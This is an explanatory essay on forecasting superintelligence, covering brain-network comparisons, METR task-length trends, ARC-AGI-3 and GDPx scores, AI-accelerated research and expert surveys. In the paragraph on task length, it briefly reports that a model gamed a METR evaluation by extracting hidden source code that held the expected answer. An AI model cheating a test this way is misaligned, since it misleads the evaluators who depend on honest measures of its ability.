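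Grid cells, neurons that help a rat keep track of where it is, seemed to be an example. Each fires when the rat reaches any of a set of points that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. In 2018, researchers trained networks to work out their position from their speed and direction, and reported that some units had developed similar patterns. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete checked how often this happens by training more than 11,000 networks with different settings. About 90% learned the task, but only about a tenth of those had units that looked like grid cells. Whether the patterns appeared depended on the researchers' choices, especially how the network had to encode its position in its output.

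Ben Sorscher and colleagues, whose own networks had developed grid patterns, replied that their theory predicted which design choices would produce those patterns. Even if it did, most of the successful networks tracked their position without anything like a grid cell, so success at the task isn't evidence that a network works like a rat's brain.

A study of language models found a closer resemblance. According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel without our awareness. We become aware of information, meaning that we can report it and reason with it, when it enters a shared "workspace" that the other processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a similar workspace in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

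Researchers measured how a small change in a language model's internal activity would affect its chance of producing each word or word piece in its vocabulary, immediately or later. They averaged the results over a thousand texts to find patterns of activity that make the model more likely to produce a word in general, not just in one passage. These patterns, which they called the J-space, account for less than a tenth of the variation in activity at any layer.

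The J-space did more than prepare words. When the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, the J-space contained 9 and then 7. They also gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as its word for hello, but it continued the passage in good Spanish. When they suppressed the entire J-space, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly at complicated reasoning.

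The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, considered this a landmark. But their paper *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) also lists differences between the model and the brain. In the brain, loops of neurons keep a thought active, whereas the model's signals pass through its layers in one direction for each word. The brain probably has special cells for the workspace, while the model uses the same units for everything. The model also lacks a body and a lasting memory of events.

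Nobody designed the model to have a workspace, so this is better evidence than the grid cells were that brains and machines can arrive at the same organisation. It also shows how different the underlying mechanisms can be. However, Gurnee and colleagues had a theory of the brain in mind when they decided what to look for. The model had also learned from a huge amount of human writing, and may have picked up a human division of labour from it. A machine that learned mainly from chemistry experiments, for example, might not develop that division.

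The most obvious difference between brains and neural networks is how much language they need to learn from. Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to an estimate from the BabyLM Challenge, a 2023 contest to train language models on a similar number of words. The language model Chinchilla was trained on roughly a trillion words, ten thousand times as many.

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, has argued that this comparison leaves out what children see. By his reckoning, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes per second:

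16,000 h × 3,600 s/h × 2 × 10⁶ bytes/s ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes.

A child takes in about as much visual data as all the text used to train a large language model. But one second of vision is usually much like the last, so far less of it is new. Blind children also learn to talk without this data, so vision can't be what makes up for children hearing far fewer words than a model reads. Either evolution gives children a large head start or they learn more efficiently, and probably both. This weakens any argument that uses the brain's size to estimate the size of network required. A network could still reach the same ability by reading ten thousand times as many words as a child hears, if that much text exists.

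### Forecasts from AI's own record

The simplest forecast that doesn't rely on the brain extends the trend in what AI systems have already done. The most popular starting point is METR's measure of the length of tasks these systems can finish. METR published an update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports from the update that the leading systems can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

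Turning this into a date takes the same formula that the early forecasters used for hardware, and the calculation doesn't depend on neurons. If a working week is 40 hours and a working year is 2,000, a year-long task is 50 times as long as a week-long one, which is about 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50). If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI systems would manage a year's work in the summer of 2028. If each takes seven months, which was METR's earlier estimate for the whole period since 2019, they would do so in early 2030.

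Predicting superintelligence from task length depends on whether task length measures what it seems to measure, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. METR (2026) found in June that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting this as a success gives a longer task length than counting it as a failure. Faisal adds that the systems in the November update still fell short of people on work that calls for judgement, where no computer can check the answer.

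The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this bias affects the whole trend. Evaluators select tidy tasks because they need ones that a computer can score, but real work is messy. Naam relies on figures from inside OpenAI and Google, which show AI completing much shorter tasks than METR's chart would suggest. He writes that the task length at an 80% success rate inside OpenAI also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. These figures are closer to what people want to know than a benchmark is, but they cover only a few months at OpenAI and depend on which jobs employees choose to hand over.

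Scores on benchmarks that test learning have risen even faster. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People who have never seen the games can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and the foundation's revised paper put the best score at 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. By 3 September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

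These percentages aren't the share of puzzles solved. On each level, the score is

(human's actions ÷ AI's actions)², up to a maximum of 1,

where the human is the second-best of ten first-time players. A system that takes ten times as many actions as the human gets 1%. One that solves every level with 26% more actions than the human gets about 63%.

The score also depends on the harness, the software through which the model plays. All the scores above come from the standard harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved more of its earlier reasoning. OpenAI had found the same effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 7.8% on the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action.

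Some of the improvement may also be narrower than it looks. Developers knew the test's format when they trained the later models. On a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and did worse on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. ARC Prize's organisers say that even a perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that this is because the puzzles are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same result.

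Long pieces of professional work are a harder test. On 2 November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a set of tasks in eleven fields with an eight-hour limit per task. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) ("The best AI agent couldn't pass 12% in the new test") reports that the best system, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of them. Every model scored zero in law. Safety filters blocked some work in fields such as biology, so the figures slightly understate what the models could do. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) repeats OpenAI's claim that the model answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and statistical analysis correctly on all five attempts.

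Forecasters would expect human-level AI almost immediately if they looked only at ARC-AGI-3, but later if they looked only at GDPx. Neither result shows which kind of test better predicts general intelligence.

The forecasts with the most dramatic conclusions start from the automation of AI research. METR investigated how much Anthropic's AI systems were speeding up the company's work. Zvi Mowshowitz summarises METR's report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks before publication, so outsiders can't check the part that matters most to the forecast. Cotra, whose 2020 forecast started from the brain, now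 works at METR and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the company's own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Faster research leads to superintelligence only if the problems don't get harder even faster. In an older post that Gwern quotes, Naam considered what would happen if the difficulty of designing a mind grew with the square of its intelligence. Suppose a whole team of human designers has an intelligence of 1 and can just manage to design a mind of intelligence 1. An AI of intelligence 2 could then solve a design problem twice as hard, but the mind it designed would have an intelligence of only √2, or about 1.4, which is less than its own.

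Naam's square is a guess, and his model assumes that each designer starts from scratch. Real developers improve an existing system and can run thousands of copies of it. If METR's estimate is right, AI's help with research has outweighed the growing difficulty so far, at least at Anthropic. It is unclear whether this will continue, and facts about the brain don't help answer that question.

### Sceptics and surveys

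Some of the best-known critics of today's AI still think machines will eventually surpass people. LeCun is one of them, but he told the French magazine *Alliancy* in September 2026 that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks a machine must learn how the physical world works, largely by watching it, so that it can predict what its actions will do and plan. The psychologist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training examples and fail unpredictably on others. He wants engineers to combine them with explicit symbols and rules. In September he also disputed the suggestion that GPT-6 Astra was a general intelligence, according to the Spanish newspaper *Expansión*.

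GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 challenges both Marcus and LeCun, though it also supports them a little. ARC Prize found that the model reduced each unfamiliar game to a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the game. This suggests that Marcus was right about the value of symbols, but the network came up with them without a separate rule-based program. The model also predicted the results of its actions and planned, as LeCun thinks an intelligent system must, though only in a very small and orderly world. Marcus can fairly cite Ning's unfamiliar puzzle, and LeCun can say that nobody has shown the same ability in a physical setting such as a kitchen.

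Expert forecasts are spread over decades. In a survey from April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median 80% chance that, before 2100, most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) in 2047. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the typical prediction in July 2026 was October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a weaker version.

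Part of this gap comes from the definitions. The institute's panel had to imagine an AI better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, a more demanding standard than the Metaculus questions use. Small changes of wording can matter even more. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some of them when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2047. They asked others when machines could take over every *occupation*, and the median was 2116. An occupation is largely made of tasks, so the two answers should be fairly close. The 69-year difference suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

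The experts may also be too slow to change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. But all these surveys are about machines that match people, and a forecaster who expects such machines in 2032 may have no opinion about when, or whether, far more intelligent ones will follow.

### What the brain still contributes

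Trend forecasts rely on brains in two ways, even though they don't need a figure for the brain's capacity. First, brains prove that general intelligence is physically possible. AI systems now provide independent evidence that many separate abilities are possible, but people are still the only clear example of all of them together. Without that example, a forecaster who saw a model fail every legal task on GDPx might reasonably wonder whether general intelligence was possible. Second, brains achieve general intelligence with 20 watts and fewer than 100 million words of childhood conversation. This suggests that engineers have a lot of room to improve on their present methods, whether or not they borrow the brain's.

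Human performance also serves as a standard of comparison. METR measures tasks in hours of human work, ARC Prize counts human actions, and the survey panels imagine human professionals. These comparisons don't assume that the machine works like a brain, but they become less useful where superintelligence would begin. A problem that no person could solve has no length in human hours. On ARC-AGI-3, a system that needs half as many actions as the human baseline gets the same score as one that needs exactly as many. A trend measured this way can show machines approaching and passing human performance, but not how far they have surpassed it.

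The brain doesn't prove that anything much more intelligent is possible. Similarly, birds proved that something heavier than air could fly, but no bird flies faster than sound, so the engineers who built the first supersonic aircraft in the 1940s had to rely on aerodynamics and the example of bullets. Chess programs are perhaps the closest equivalent to those bullets, since they show that human ability isn't the limit for one kind of thinking, but nobody has yet seen this shown for general intelligence.
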